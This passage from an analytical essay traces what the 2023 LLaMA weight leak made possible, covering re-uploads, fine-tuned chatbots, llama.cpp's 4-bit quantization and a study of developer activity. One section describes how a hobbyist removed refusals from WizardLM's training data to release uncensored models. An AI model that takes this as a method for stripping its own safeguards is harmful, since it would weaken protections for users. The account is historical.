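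The dates do not show whether Alpaca used the leaked weights or weights obtained through Meta. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software projects, dates the creation of Alpaca's GitHub repository to 10 March, a week after the leak and two weeks after Meta's announcement. Training took three hours, so it could have fit into either period. According to The Stanford Daily, the whole project took less than two months, so some of the work may have come before LLaMA, since writing the 52,000 examples did not require the model.

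Even if the team used leaked weights, the leak probably did not speed up Alpaca's release by much. The torrent contained somebody's personal download link, so Meta had approved at least one applicant within a week of its announcement. If Stanford had needed to wait three weeks, until 17 March, the team could have announced Alpaca about a week later than it did, because the examples were ready and training took only three hours. The leak would have made a big difference only if Meta had turned Stanford down or left it waiting for months.

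### The unofficial re-uploads

The most widely used early re-upload on Hugging Face came from the account decapoda-research. The original page is gone, but baffo32 (2023) preserved a copy with its change history in *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*. The user dustydecapod uploaded the smallest LLaMA model on 5 March, two days after the torrent appeared, and replaced it with a more reliable conversion on 8 March.

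This copy was attractive because it had already been converted for Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for loading and training models, which many programmers used. In mid-March, Transformers could not yet load LLaMA unless the user installed a version modified by another programmer, Jason Phang. Meta distributed the weights in its own format, so an approved researcher who wanted to use the library had to download Meta's files and convert them. Somebody who used decapoda-research's copy could skip the application, the wait for an answer and the conversion.

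Meta's lawyers were pursuing copies like this one, with mixed success. When osanseviero told one uploader about Meta's takedown request, the uploader replied that the company might also be interested in two other copies, including decapoda-research's version of the largest model. Decapoda-research's copy of the smallest model was still online on 30 May, 86 days after it went up, when linhvu (2023) duplicated it as *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf*. It was no longer publicly available by late October. A demonstration program on Hugging Face failed to find it, and the request number in the error log encodes the date 29 October 2023.

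Removing that one copy would not have cut off access for long. The uploader of *LLama 7B Hugging Face model* reused decapoda-research's note about the licence and offered to delete the files if they broke any rules. *LLaMA-7B-HF* (2023), an entry in Featherless AI's model catalogue, dates another copy to 6 April. The user Neko-Institute-of-Science uploaded that copy and later posted the full weights of OPT-175B.

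Another re-upload, by the account huggyllama, became a standard starting point for later projects. Featherless AI's *llama-7b* dates it to 3 April. In the description of *llama-7b*, huggyllama asked people to use the files only if Meta had already granted them access and they had lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The description linked to Meta's application form, but complying with the request was voluntary. Hartford's published instructions use a single command to download the files and include no step for proving Meta's permission.

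### Alpaca-LoRA and the unfiltered WizardLM models

Eric J. Wang, who had finished a master's degree at Stanford in 2020, started the *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) repository on the afternoon Stanford announced Alpaca. He wanted to reproduce Alpaca on a consumer GPU using LoRA, and he could copy the training examples Stanford had already published. His code took the base model from decapoda-research. About 31 hours after his first upload, Wang announced in the repository that the LoRA add-on was ready for anyone to use. Training it had taken less than five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

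He evidently knew that many of his users would not have Meta's approval. His to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!" He also described his script for downloading LLaMA as intended for research, the use Meta's licence allowed, although the script bypassed Meta's application process.

The settings that tloen, in *alpaca-lora-7b*, published show how much of the finished model came from LLaMA. (Wang used the name tloen online.) The command names decapoda-research's copy as the base and sets $r$, the width of the LoRA correction, to 16. It trains corrections for four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so the add-on has

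$$4 \times 32 \times (2 \times 4096 \times 16) \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

numbers. The smallest LLaMA has about 6.74 billion. Wang's contribution was therefore a quarter of one per cent of the numbers needed to run Alpaca-LoRA, and the rest were LLaMA's.

Other people's versions had the same dependence. *alpaca-lora*, a copy of Wang's project adapted for a larger LLaMA, changed the base model to decapoda-research's copy of that size.

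Hartford's models also combined a laboratory's recipe with a re-upload. Researchers at Microsoft and their colleagues had made WizardLM by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 instructions of varying difficulty. Many of the training answers came from ChatGPT and included refusals, so WizardLM learned to refuse some requests too. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* describes how he removed as many of the refusals as he could find, downloaded huggyllama's copy of the smallest LLaMA, and repeated WizardLM's training as exactly as he could. The run took about 26 hours on four rented A100s.

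His instructions also show that he relied on the original team for almost everything except the filtered data and the base model. They include steps for downloading WizardLM's training script, its test script and a script for handling weight differences. To avoid using re-uploads of LLaMA, Hartford would have needed either Meta's approval or a different base model, and a different base model would not have reproduced the model he was trying to copy. He published at least four models this way in the weeks that followed and uploaded another, *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored* (ehartford, 2023), on 18 June.

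### What a default base model proves

If a project's code names a re-upload, that is good evidence of which copy the project's users downloaded. Anybody who ran Wang's script unchanged automatically downloaded decapoda-research's copy. That must have included people who would never have looked for a torrent, and perhaps some who did not realise that the files had been posted without Meta's permission. A published training command is also good evidence of which files the author trained on.

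Naming the re-upload is weaker evidence that the author lacked Meta's approval. An approved researcher might have named it too, since other people could not have used a folder on the researcher's own computer. Huggyllama's description was, at least formally, addressed to approved researchers. So Wang and Hartford almost certainly trained on unofficial copies, but one or both may have been able to use official ones.

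The available evidence also covers hobbyists better than laboratories. PEFT, the Hugging Face library that Wang used, saves the base model's name in a configuration file beside each LoRA add-on it trains. Hugging Face's Librarian Bot, an automated account that fills gaps in model descriptions, read one of these files and proposed listing decapoda-research's copy as the base of a user's Alpaca add-on. Huggyllama's page eventually listed 582 add-ons and only 17 complete fine-tuned models. Many of those add-ons may date from long after the spring of 2023, and the list does not show how many of their makers had Meta's approval.

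Universities mostly published complete models or weight differences, which need not include a record of which copy of LLaMA was used. Nobody can tell from the weights either, because the leaked files apparently matched Meta's. A survey of configuration files would therefore find many hobbyists using re-uploads and almost no laboratories, even if half the laboratories had used them too.

### Vicuna, Koala and the other laboratory models

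The group that made Vicuna, which soon took the name LMSYS, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training the 13-billion-weight version at about $300, for one day on eight A100s. The group asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. The group called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It described LLaMA only as the base model and did not mention how its members had got the weights.

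LMSYS said in *FastChat* that it was publishing a weight difference to comply with LLaMA's licence. This makes it more likely that someone in the group had accepted the licence through Meta, though people with a leaked copy could also have wanted to avoid a legal dispute. The group had members at five universities, so it had several chances of getting approval.

*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) also does not say where the team got its LLaMA weights. The team trained Koala in six hours on eight A100s, for less than $100, using public conversations with ChatGPT and several existing datasets, including Alpaca's 52,000 examples. About 100 paid raters compared Koala with Alpaca on 180 questions that real users had posted online, and judged Koala at least as good 70 per cent of the time. A version of Koala trained only on text from ChatGPT did slightly better than the version trained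 on all the datasets. The team restricted its demonstration to academic use under LLaMA's licence, and young-geng, in *Koala*, posted the difference between Koala's weights and LLaMA's with the same restriction.

Vicuna came out 34 days after Meta's announcement and Koala 38 days after it, so their makers had twice as long to get approval as the Alpaca team. The teams behind later laboratory models had even longer. LLaVA, a version of Vicuna that can also answer questions about pictures, followed in April. Guanaco appeared in May to demonstrate QLoRA, a technique that compresses the base model to four bits per weight while training a LoRA add-on. This allowed the Guanaco team to fine-tune the largest LLaMA on a single data-centre GPU.

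Meta probably denied LLaMA to some laboratories, given its low approval rate for OPT-175B, and the table leaves out any that gave up as a result. But an established group at a major university was a much better candidate than the average applicant.

### GPT4All

It is harder to tell where GPT4All's LLaMA weights came from. Nomic AI, a small company that made software for exploring large datasets, built the model in late March. The team collected about a million questions and answers from an OpenAI model between 20 and 26 March, discarded more than half, and used the remaining 437,605 to train a LoRA add-on for the smallest LLaMA (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, *GPT4All*, 2023). The project cost about $1,300 in computing and OpenAI fees.

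GPT4All's developers came closer than any university team to connecting their model with the leak. They wrote that several "grassroots efforts" had fine-tuned LLaMA, "whose weights were leaked on BitTorrent", and that GPT4All had started as one of them. This suggests that they used leaked weights, but they did not say so directly, and a company that did research could also have applied to Meta for access as an industrial laboratory.

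On an early version of its *GPT4All* page, Nomic AI said it was "not distributing a LLaMa 7B checkpoint", meaning a saved copy of the model's weights. The same page offered a complete model that users could run on their own computers, with each weight stored in four bits. Because this model combined LLaMA with only a small add-on, it consisted almost entirely of LLaMA's weights, even in compressed form. In practice, Nomic AI was giving everybody a slightly altered, lower-precision copy of the model that Meta was still distributing by application. Nomic AI listed the separate add-on, *gpt4all-lora*, under a licence that allows commercial use, although Meta's licence for the base model did not.

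This makes it harder to work out what would have happened without the leak. If Meta had approved Nomic AI and nobody had leaked the weights, publishing the company's compressed model would itself have been a leak. So would publishing Hartford's models or any other complete derivative. Nomic AI might also have been more cautious if it would have been the first to make the weights public, rather than one of many sharing files that were already public.

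### Which models needed the leak

Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala, WizardLM, LLaVA and Guanaco could have been made without the leak, because their makers all worked at universities or large industrial laboratories and published in ways compatible with gated access. This does not prove that they all got the weights from Meta, but the leak could have saved them only the wait for approval and whatever time a convenient re-upload saved. For most of them that was probably days or weeks. LLaVA also depended on Vicuna, so any delay to Vicuna would have delayed it too.

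**Alpaca-LoRA and the unfiltered WizardLM models depended on the leak.** Wang, who made Alpaca-LoRA, and Hartford, who made the WizardLM models, both started from re-uploaded LLaMA weights, and neither obviously qualified for access. The case for dependence is stronger for Hartford's models because he published complete weights. Wang could conceivably have made his add-on with Meta's approval and published it without bypassing Meta's access restrictions. But the point of his project was to let people run something like Alpaca at home, and hardly any of them could have done that without a public copy of LLaMA.

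It is unknown whether GPT4All and OpenAssistant's LLaMA model used leaked weights or weights obtained from Meta. Nomic AI's account suggests that GPT4All used the leak, and its complete download was certainly possible only because Meta's access restrictions had failed. OpenAssistant's volunteers had gathered their own training conversations and had the backing of a research non-profit, which might or might not have been enough for Meta to grant them access. They also trained a version on Pythia, a family of models that anybody could download, and Anand and colleagues included that version in their comparison of models. Without LLaMA, the project would still have produced a chatbot, though probably a weaker one.

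By this count, six of the ten entries could have appeared without the leak. The proportion would be much lower in a list of everything people built on LLaMA, because this list includes only models that became well known, and laboratories had the staff and reputation to promote theirs. The count suggests that the leak had little to do with whether the leading academic chatbots existed. It does not show that the leak caused only two to four tenths of the activity.

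### How the laboratories' recipes spread

The leak had a larger effect on what happened after a laboratory published its recipe. On 18 March, five days after Alpaca's release, Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) listed what people had built that week. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, noted that the weights had not been widely released, "legitimately, at least". Besides two blog posts, the list has thirteen projects, and it credits only Alpaca to a university. Four of the others let people run or retrain Alpaca themselves: Alpaca-LoRA, a guide by Replicate, and two programs for personal computers.

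Stanford had not released Alpaca's weights when those projects appeared, so all four depended on outsiders having LLaMA's weights. If LLaMA had not leaked, people without Meta's approval could still have used the 52,000 examples to fine-tune a weaker model that anybody could download.

Berkeley released Koala only as a weight difference, which was unusable without LLaMA. TheBloke, a prolific independent uploader, reports in *Koala* that he used Berkeley's own software to combine the difference with a re-upload of the smallest LLaMA, then posted the complete model. For the 13-billion-weight Koala, he used a copy of LLaMA from his own Hugging Face account. He also made compressed versions for home computers. Anyone could now download Koala in one step. Berkeley's researchers may well have made the model without the leak, but most people who ran it at home relied on leaked weights.

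This is the main way a derivative can owe something to the leak even if its makers got their files from Meta. The models in the table only weakly support the further idea, drawn from Sernau's memo, that outsiders' improvements sped up the laboratories in turn. Vicuna's makers adapted Alpaca's training scripts, Koala's used Alpaca's examples, and LLaVA's started from Vicuna, so in each case one laboratory built on another. Wang and Hartford took recipes from laboratories, and Hartford also rewrote another outsider's script for removing refusals from Vicuna's data.

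There are also some signs that outsiders influenced the laboratories. Anand and colleagues tested GPT4All against an Alpaca-LoRA add-on by the Hugging Face user chainyo, which they considered the best one available, but they did not build on it. Vicuna and Koala both relied heavily on ChatGPT conversations that ordinary people had posted online. Those people were not using LLaMA, though, and would have posted the same conversations if it had never leaked. If outsiders with leaked weights did speed up the laboratories that spring, they probably did so more through the software they wrote for running and training models than through the models they trained.

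## Running the models on laptops and home computers

The best-known software of this kind was llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published it on 10 March 2023, a week after the leak. Meta's own code required Nvidia hardware, as Willison noted in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, so it could not run on Apple's laptops or many other home computers. The history of llama.cpp is a good test of how much the leak mattered, because Meta had designed its gated access for laboratories, and most people who wanted to run LLaMA at home didn't belong to one.

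### How 4-bit quantization works

Meta distributed LLaMA with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The smallest model has 6.74 billion weights, so it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, more than a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for each one. Using fewer bits per weight therefore makes a model faster as well as easier to fit in memory.

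Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, which is far too few for a whole model. Gerganov's format gets around this by dividing the weights into blocks of 32 and fitting a separate set of sixteen values to each block. The code attached to llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* (2023), a change from May of that year, compresses a block as follows:

1. Find the weight furthest from zero and divide it by −8. The result, $d$, is the block's scale.
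2. Divide each weight $w_i$ by $d$ and round to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7. Call this $q_i$.
3. Store each of the 32 numbers $q_i$ in four bits, and store $d$ once for the whole block.
4. When the model runs, use $d \times q_i$ in place of $w_i$.

Suppose the weight furthest from zero is −0.40. The scale is then 0.05, and the block can hold only multiples of 0.05 from −0.40 to 0.35. A weight of 0.13 becomes 0.15, and a weight of 0.02 becomes zero. If the block also contained a weight of −4.0, the scale would rise to 0.5 and both of those weights would become zero. Only the 31 weights sharing a block with the large one would be affected, which is why small blocks work better than one scale for all the weights. Rounding details may have changed between March and May, but the basic method did not. On 14 March, a contributor to *GPTQ Quantization (3-bit and 4-bit)*, a discussion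 opened by MarkSchmidty (2023), described the program as using blocks of 32 and rounding to the nearest value.

The name "4-bit" slightly understates the size, because each block also has to store its scale. The first format used a 32-bit number for this, which adds one bit per weight:

$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 32}{32} = 5 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

On 19 May the developers cut the scale to 16 bits, which reduced the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

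| Format | Smallest LLaMA (6.74 billion weights) | Largest LLaMA (65 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's files, 16 bits per weight | 13.5 GB | 130 GB |
| llama.cpp's first 4-bit format, 5 bits with scales | 4.2 GB | 40.6 GB |
| The format from 19 May 2023, 4.5 bits with scales | 3.8 GB | 36.6 GB |

These calculations fit the sizes that people reported at the time. Gerganov's original instructions for llama.cpp included output from a test run that listed the smallest model at 4,017 megabytes. The program counts 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte, so this is 4.21 billion bytes, the size expected at five bits per weight. Gerganov estimated that the largest model would need about 40 gigabytes. Four bits per weight without scales would have required only 32.5 gigabytes, so he seems to have included the scales in his estimate.

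Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. The llama.cpp developers measured the loss with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a sample of text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the May figures, 4-bit compression raised the perplexity of the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, from 5.91 to 6.16, or about 4 per cent. It raised the 13-billion-weight model's from 5.25 to 5.39. The compressed 13-billion-weight model, at 7.6 gigabytes, therefore predicted text better than the uncompressed 7-billion-weight model, at 13 gigabytes. Compression also cut the smallest model's time per token from 128 to 50 milliseconds on four processor threads.

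Gerganov did not have these measurements in March, and wrote that he did not yet know how much quantization affected the text. The loss of quality was probably larger then, because the program also rounded its intermediate results to four bits.

### How Gerganov wrote llama.cpp

Gerganov described the program's origins to The Changelog, a software podcast, about five days after publishing it. He had studied physics, worked in the software industry, and wrote programs for fun. In 2022 he was building ggml, a small library for the matrix arithmetic that machine learning relies on. He had thought of neural networks as wasted effort, but he tested the library by running GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and posted the result online. He said there was "basically no interest", so he decided to move on.

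A day or two later, OpenAI published Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights anyone could download. Gerganov realised he had already written about 90 per cent of the code he needed to run it. His version, whisper.cpp, was popular, and other programmers turned it into phone apps and made it run in a web page.

Gerganov built his LLaMA port on earlier work. He had already written 4-bit code as an experiment for Whisper. He also had a working port of GPT-J, an openly downloadable model with 6 billion weights from EleutherAI, and he found that LLaMA's design differed from GPT-J's only in minor ways. After Meta announced LLaMA, he worked out that even the largest version could fit on a MacBook if he compressed it. On Friday 10 March, he came home from work and adapted the GPT-J code to run LLaMA.

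The project's history supports his account. The first files that Gerganov (2023) uploaded to *llama.cpp* date from 20:56 that evening, and the last of that night's changes came shortly before one in the morning. The program used the time as its random seed, and the seed in his published test run corresponds to half past nine in Sofia. The model produced about eighteen tokens a second. Its output began sensibly but usually deteriorated after thirty or forty tokens, and Gerganov warned that he had "no idea if it works correctly". Only the smallest LLaMA model worked at first.

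Gerganov had LLaMA weights by 10 March, but it is unclear where he got them. When the podcast's hosts asked whether he had needed to agree to Meta's terms, he replied, "I submitted a form, but…" and the conversation turned to jokes. He said he had read the terms and thought he was fine because he was not distributing the model. The unfinished sentence suggests that Meta had not answered and that he had used a leaked copy, though he could also have meant that he had sent in the form without taking the terms very seriously.

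How much the leak mattered to llama.cpp depends on whether Meta would have given its developer, Georgi Gerganov, access to the weights. If Meta had approved him, he could have released llama.cpp the same evening without the leak. If Meta had ignored or rejected him, he would have had to write the program from Meta's public code and ask somebody with the weights to test it.

### What the program could do in its first days

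Willison ran the smallest LLaMA on his laptop on the night of 10 March, and the 13-billion-weight model the next morning. Meta had compared the larger model favourably with GPT-3, and Willison had expected to wait years before he could run anything like it at home. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (2023) records his steps. He downloaded the weights, compiled llama.cpp, converted Meta's file to the format it used, and compressed the smallest model from 13 gigabytes to 3.9.

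Willison typed the beginning of a sentence about the first man on the moon, and the smallest model completed it with Neil Armstrong's age and the date of the landing, both correct. It also wrote a usable Python function for reading a file. But when he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed pairs of other animals. The larger model, given beavers, soon got stuck repeating the word "beaver". He could not get LLaMA to summarise a text. These failures were typical of a base model, and Alpaca, which came out two days later, addressed them.

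Others then tried much weaker hardware. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko got the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 gigabytes of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March, Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A paragraph of 130 tokens would take about seven seconds at the speed of Gerganov's Mac, 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly an hour on the phone. In Gerganov's test run, the model and its working memory took up about 4.5 gigabytes, slightly more than the Raspberry Pi had, so it presumably had to keep fetching parts of the model from its memory card. These tests showed that LLaMA could run on such devices, but only a recent MacBook was fast enough for ordinary use.

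### The other route, through gaming graphics cards

People with gaming PCs were running compressed versions of LLaMA before llama.cpp existed. On 9 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*, saved by cedrickchee (2023), added instructions for graphics cards with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory. The same update linked to a torrent of LLaMA weights already converted for the popular chatbot programs. By 11 March, a new torrent contained weights already compressed to four bits, so users could skip that step as well.

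One of those chatbot programs was text-generation-webui, which lets people chat with a model in a web browser. Its compression method was GPTQ, which researchers had published in October 2022, four months before LLaMA. A programmer known as qwopqwop200 had adapted it for LLaMA. Gerganov's method rounds each weight separately, whereas GPTQ compresses the weights in sequence and, after rounding some of them, adjusts the rest to offset the error. According to text-generation-webui's *GPTQ models (4 bit mode)*, the smallest LLaMA compressed this way fits on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, and the second-largest on one with 24.

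The GPU users and the llama.cpp developers soon began to exchange ideas. On 11 March, the day after Gerganov published his program, MarkSchmidty proposed adding GPTQ to it. Gerganov replied that he had only glanced at the paper and asked for a simple example. Another contributor, Ayushk4, compared GPTQ with plain rounding on the two smaller LLaMA models and found that GPTQ gave worse results in one common setup and better results in others. A third, blackhole89, wrote code that cut the time per token for a more precise 4-bit format on ordinary PC processors from a second or two to less than half a second.

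This happened within four days of the program's release, and it is the sort of cumulative improvement that Sernau described in his Google memo. Ayushk4 and blackhole89 needed LLaMA weights to run these tests, and the discussion doesn't show whether Meta had approved them. But blackhole89 suggested starting from compressed weights that somebody had already uploaded to Hugging Face, and dustydecapod, who had posted the best-known early re-upload, also took part. At least some of the developers therefore assumed that public copies were available.

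### Where the instructions sent people for the weights

Llama.cpp did not include Meta's weights. Gerganov instructed users to "obtain the original LLaMA model weights" and put them in a folder, but did not say where to find them. A researcher approved by Meta could follow these instructions without using a leaked file.

Other guides directed readers to unofficial copies. Willison offered his readers a choice between Meta's application form and the torrent, which he called "this cheeky pull request" because a proposed change on Meta's GitHub page linked to it. The guide for graphics cards gave a torrent. By July 2023, text-generation-webui's *LLaMA model* (2023) recommended downloading unofficial re-uploads from Hugging Face and listed a torrent as the alternative.

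Dalai (2023), an installer that a programmer called cocktailpeanut published on 12 March, simplified installation the most. One command installed llama.cpp and downloaded the model, and a second opened a chat page in the browser. According to Dalai's instructions, the download came from llama-dl, Presser's mirror of the leaked files. Users therefore got LLaMA without applying to Meta, and could easily have been unaware of the application form.

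None of these guides counts the people who used leaked copies. They do show that within about a week of the leak, the easiest ways to run LLaMA at home bypassed Meta's approval process. Without the leak, Dalai could have installed the program but not the model, and Meta would probably have denied access to many Dalai users.

### Whether home use needed the leak

Nearly everyone who ran LLaMA at home in March 2023 needed the leak to do so. The roughly 4,000 researchers Meta had approved could legally have run it with llama.cpp, but many of them had proper GPUs at work and less reason to care whether a model ran on a laptop. It is harder to tell whether people would have run some other language model at home without the leak.

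Hobbyists could technically have run a language model at home without LLaMA, and some had been doing so since at least June 2021. *Setting Up Local GPT-J6B With KoboldAI on Windows* (Jaxanon, 2021) explained how to run GPT-J on a home PC, but this took an expensive graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, such as an RTX 3090. Gerganov's ggml library later removed the need for the card. By mid-March 2023, its instructions described GPT-J producing eight tokens a second on his MacBook. This version still needed 16 gigabytes of memory because it kept the weights at 16 bits. At five bits each, GPT-J's 6 billion weights would take up 3.75 gigabytes, slightly less than the smallest LLaMA. The evening of work that got LLaMA running on a laptop could have done the same for a compressed GPT-J.

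Programmers quickly adapted the software to other models. On 16 March, six days after llama.cpp came out, Willison recorded in *80 posts tagged “llama”* that Nouamane Tazi had adapted it for BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ was a version of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models that anyone could download from July 2022 under a licence that permitted some commercial use. The 7-billion-weight BLOOMZ ran at sixteen tokens a second on a MacBook, close to the speed of LLaMA in Gerganov's test. Gerganov added support for the Cerebras models by 31 March. In April, TurboPilot (2023) used Gerganov's library to run Salesforce's 6-billion-weight code-writing model in 4 gigabytes of memory.

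These ports show that the software did not depend on LLaMA's design, and that a good open model would have reached laptops within days of its release. But they are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the leak, because Tazi adapted llama.cpp after it had become famous. He might never have started if Gerganov's program had been useful only to Meta's approved researchers.

The best reason to doubt that GPT-J or BLOOMZ could have replaced LLaMA is that both were already available and neither had set off anything comparable. Willison had found every earlier open model wanting in some way, including GPT-J, which was free and ran in Gerganov's own library. LLaMA added quality at a small size. Licences probably weren't his main objection to the earlier models, since LLaMA's terms were stricter than BLOOMZ's.

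This comparison is not entirely fair to the older models, because they came out before ChatGPT. The GPT-2 port that drew little interest in 2022 might have found an audience in March 2023, at least for a few days. GPT-J had also never had a simple 4-bit version for laptops. Gerganov thought the excitement came from ChatGPT and the idea of having a chat assistant on one's own device, neither of which depended on LLaMA. He considered Whisper, which he had also ported, more useful than LLaMA.

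A compressed GPT-J would probably have attracted some of the same people, but far fewer, and fewer of them would have stayed. Willison's early tests suggest that the smallest LLaMA was barely good enough to be exciting. A noticeably weaker model would have written worse otter puns and gotten less of the history right.

The size of the audience affected how much work people put into the software. Gerganov abandoned his GPT-2 experiment when nobody responded to it. He told The Changelog that he did not want to spend much time on llama.cpp and hoped to get it to a state where others would help. Others soon did, because thousands of people could run the program. If only approved researchers had been able to use it, it might have remained one more example in the ggml library, alongside GPT-J.

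Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, suggests what would have happened without the leak. OpenAI had published its weights openly, the model worked well, and Gerganov's port attracted a large and active group of contributors. He would very likely have done the same for the first good language model that anybody could download. On this view, the leak made language models spread to home computers earlier, by however long that model would have taken to arrive. The latest plausible date is July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2.

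### The community since 2023

People who ran LLaMA at home gathered on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum that soon became a place to get help with the software. For example, text-generation-webui's *Windows installation guide* referred anyone who had trouble to a step-by-step post there about installing LLaMA.

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied why people in the group used open models, what put them off, and how they solved problems together. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from more than 61,000 commenters, covering the period from 10 March 2023, the day llama.cpp came out, to 30 January 2025. They sorted the posts by topic with software, then closely read 134 of the most discussed ones.

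Members mostly wanted control. They disliked commercial services that changed without notice and broke their work, and they did not want to send private data to a company. One used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. Cost mattered too, though running models at home did not always save money. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Another worked out that a new Apple computer would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Members also complained that the software was hard to install and that local models were worse than the best commercial ones.

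In several of the study's examples, outsiders built on one another's work. One member fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing time and produced them in three sizes. Another member, tired of llama.cpp updates that broke older files, made a more stable version called KoboldCpp. These projects needed many people to have the same weights on their own machines, which gated access would have prevented.

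The study is less helpful for separating the effect of the leak from that of Meta's later releases. Llama 2 came out 130 days into the study period of almost 700 days, so for more than four-fifths of that time members could get a good model from Meta without the leak. One member wrote that without Meta's models "we wouldn't have half as many interesting" projects, but that member was defending Meta's open releases, so the comment is little evidence about the torrent's effect. The researchers also chose posts with many comments, and most of those may come from later years, when the group was larger. The study does establish that people had lasting reasons to run models at home, so the boom of March 2023 was not just the thrill of using something that Meta had tried to keep back.

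That makes the leak look less necessary in the long run. If people wanted privacy, control and low running costs, they would have taken up local models once good ones became freely available, whoever published them. The leak could still have had a lasting effect on which tools they used. Gerganov's llama.cpp had more than four months of public testing before Llama 2, and a later start might have given a competitor the lead. Its history isn't enough to settle this, because nobody knows which other programs would have appeared without the leak.

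On 20 February 2026, Willison reported that Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, was joining Hugging Face, an established AI company. He credited Gerganov's program llama.cpp, which made LLaMA run on a much wider range of machines, with having "kicked off the local model movement", and did not mention the leak. In June 2026, Gerganov wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small programming tasks, on his own Mac or gaming graphics card. The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen and publishes its weights for anyone to download.

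## What the developer activity data show

Projects such as llama.cpp show what particular people did with the leaked weights, but not how much activity LLaMA caused overall. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure that overall effect. Habibi, an economist, thought companies might give away expensive models partly because outsiders then do useful research with them. The study compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 other programmers and estimated that the researchers' activity on GitHub rose by 40 to 140 per cent after Meta's announcement. There are good reasons to doubt that the rise was so large, and stronger reasons to doubt that the leak caused it.

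### How Habibi compared the two groups

Habibi found the researchers by collecting papers from 2019 onwards that had official code on GitHub, using a language model to pick out those about large language models, and listing everyone who had contributed to their code, except Meta's employees. The comparison group came from 20 popular projects with no direct link to AI, including the Godot game engine and the text editor Neovim. GitHub counts code changes, reviews, bug reports and proposed changes to other people's projects as contributions.

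Habibi's method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change. Suppose researchers go from five contributions a week to eight, while other programmers go from five to six. The researchers gained three, but the other programmers gained one without LLaMA, so the estimated effect is two. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without LLaMA. If something else made only the researchers busier that spring, the method wrongly counts the extra contributions as an effect of LLaMA.

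Habibi followed both groups for 21 weeks, from around the new year to late May. In the week after Meta's announcement on 24 February, the researchers' activity fell sharply compared with the other group's. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi suggested that researchers had spent the first week exploring the new model instead of working on their own projects. But Meta was still handling applications that week, so few of the 6,400 can have had the weights, though some may have been reading Meta's paper.

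Because of this dip, Habibi left the first week out of the main estimates. Another version used daily data and ended on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, in case excitement over that model had caused the rise.

| Estimated rise in researchers' activity | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly data, to late May | 120% | 135% | 89% |
| The same, allowing each group its own steady trend | 134% | 145% | 113% |
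| Daily data, to 13 March | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| The same, allowing each group its own steady trend | 62% | 59% | 75% |

Academic researchers gained more than industry researchers in the weekly data but less in the daily data. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so they don't show which group gained more. Changes to public code alone, measured separately, rose clearly in academia but not in industry.

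Habibi wrote that the study's limits "prevent strong causal claims". Language-model research was booming anyway, the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the other group's before LLaMA, and Habibi had no data on who actually used the model. Habibi aimed to show that opening up a model can stimulate research, not to measure by how much. Still, the result held up under several checks, including one that gave more weight to programmers whose earlier activity had resembled the researchers'.

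### Why the rise was probably smaller

The headline figures are averages of each person's percentage change, which can be enormous for people who had hardly used GitHub. If one researcher goes from one contribution in eight weeks to one every week, and another goes from 40 a week to 44, their increases are 700 and 10 per cent, which average 355 per cent. But their combined contributions rise by only 12 per cent, from about 40 a week to 45.

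Habibi also ran the comparison on plain counts and found a much smaller increase. Researchers made about 0.78 more contributions a week than expected. A related estimate was 1.133, which makes most sense as a ratio, meaning 13 per cent more contributions than expected. The two figures agree if the average researcher had been making about six contributions a week. Habibi pointed out that plain counts have the opposite weakness, because the busiest users dominate them. But 13 per cent is probably a better guide than 120 per cent to how much extra work people did.

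The way Habibi chose the researchers may also have inflated the rise. The list of papers dates from January 2024, and Habibi apparently did not restrict it to people who had worked on language models before LLaMA. A student who started a language-model project in March 2023 and published it that autumn would count as a researcher, but one who planned a similar project and gave up would not. The researcher group therefore includes people selected partly because they were active after February, whereas the comparison group includes anyone who ever contributed to one of 20 established projects.

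This alone could produce a gradual rise through March and April, even if LLaMA had never existed. More than a quarter of the papers Habibi collected date from 2023, so it could affect many people. Habibi tried two other ways of identifying the researchers, but both drew on the same collection of papers. A better check would keep only people who had published on language models before 24 February.

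### What Habibi's estimate says about the leak

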